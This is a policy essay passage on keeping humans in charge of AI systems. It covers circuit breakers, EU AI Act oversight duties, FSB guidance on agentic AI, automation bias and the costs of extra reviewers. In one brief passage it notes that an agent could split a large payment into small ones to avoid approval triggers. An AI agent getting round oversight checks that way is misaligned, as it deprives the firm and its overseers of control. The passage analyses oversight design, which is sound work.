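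The breaker was not the main reason prices fell. Investors were already worried about China's economy and its weakening currency, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to end that week. The index fell by about another tenth during the rest of January, after the regulator suspended the breaker. The breaker more plausibly concentrated some of the selling into a few minutes.

An American working group of exchanges and other market firms judged that the circuit breakers of March 2020 had worked as intended and found no significant evidence of a magnet effect. However, the exchanges were assessing their own safeguard, and the Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures that month. The wider gap between the American limits probably helped, because a seller who returned after the first pause had less reason to fear that the market was about to close again, but two episodes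 in such different markets cannot prove this.

A further problem with a breaker for AI agents is that people may have to take over the agents' work. A hospital that suddenly switches off a triage model can overload its staff, as happened in the hypothetical screening recall. The FSB's draft includes both a complete shutdown and a gradual one, in which tasks pass from the AI system to people in steps. A gradual shutdown is easier for staff to absorb but lets the faulty system run for longer, so it is a poor choice for a trading system that loses $10 million a minute, as Knight Capital's did.

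### The legal duty to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

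These duties do not apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment to the Act took effect that July and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as scoring loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. It is too early to measure whether Article 14 prevents any lapses.

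Htin argues that laws of this kind require an overseer to be present but do not ensure that she can oversee the system. People lose concentration when they monitor a system that nearly always works. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, for example, its pilots failed for several minutes to notice a fault in the automatic engine control. Even an overseer who concentrates may be unable to catch an error. A hospital, for instance, may have bought its AI system to find patterns that people cannot see. Htin fears that such an overseer will serve mainly to take the blame. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

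The Act requires more than a person's presence. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, point to Article 26(2), which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave the job to an untrained clerk, or to a nurse whom doctors could ignore, would break this rule.

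This answers only part of Htin's criticism. Training and authority help an overseer who has noticed an error, but the radiologists who missed rare cancers in a working clinic were already experts. Article 26(2) also sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. A regulator could interpret "support" to include enough time for each case. Without that interpretation, a hospital might comply while giving a well-trained radiologist an impossible workload. Many hospitals are not ready even for the duties as written. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act.

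### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, contains twelve non-binding sound practices. The June draft said that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene; the European list does not include incentive. The draft suggested rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, and having people who did not build an AI system monitor it after deployment. It also advised firms to investigate when staff approve nearly everything an agent recommends. Inserting test errors could help show whether staff are reading the recommendations.

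The FSB's final version is stricter about AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

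Triggers make the workload manageable. If they select one in a thousand of the million daily payments in the earlier example, two people can check nearly all of the selected payments. But payments that don't set off a trigger can go unchecked. An agent, or a criminal who has taken control of one, could split a large payment into many small ones that need no approval. Triggers can also become outdated. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

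The FSB's case studies illustrate its practices but do not test them. Its advice on approval triggers seems sensible because it directs scarce attention to the riskiest decisions, but a firm still has to check whether its reviewers catch errors in the decisions they receive.

### When does another reviewer help?

People naturally respond to a failure by adding another check. An extra reviewer who looks independently catches more errors, but may also create work for the first reviewer. Htin warns that when a person defers to an AI system, the institution appears to have two checks but has a single point of failure.

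Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 100 are wrong, and she misses 20 of those. Her manager adds an AI model that would also miss 20 by itself and wrongly flags 5% of the correct cases. The table uses the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people's errors and a model's, except in the second row. The other figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Wrong cases that get through |
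|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 |
| Add a model whose errors are independent of hers | 4 |
| Add a model that shares some of her errors | 11 |
| She also dismisses 30% of the model's correct alarms about errors she missed | 13 |
| The extra work also raises her own miss rate to 35% | 21 |

The model raises about 500 false alarms a month and finds about nine errors she missed. At ten minutes each, the false alarms take her more than 80 hours, and because nearly all the alarms are false, she may start to dismiss them too quickly. In the last row, the second check has made the results slightly worse. The manager could avoid this by giving the alarms to someone else or having the model flag fewer cases.

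The dispute between Sagan and Bunn over guards at nuclear plants centered on similar trade-offs, including that people make less effort when they know someone else is checking. The dispute has no general answer. In the MASAI trial, AI support replaced some human readings and cut radiologists' reading by nearly half, without a detectable rise in the cancers that screening missed. A well-designed system can therefore sometimes work with fewer human checks, but the result does not justify removing a second reader without replacing them.

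An extra check is easiest to justify when a single error is very expensive. Htin uses a formula from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a second reviewer, the relevant probability is that of an error which the first reviewer misses and the second would catch. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is wrong even after the first approval, that a second person would catch half of these, and that the bank would lose the whole amount. If the second approval costs $20, it is worth having only for payments above

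$20 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = $400,000

The FSB's draft similarly suggests requiring two approvals only for agents' transactions above a certain value. If the second person approves everything without looking, she catches no errors, so the $20 isn't justified for a payment of any size.
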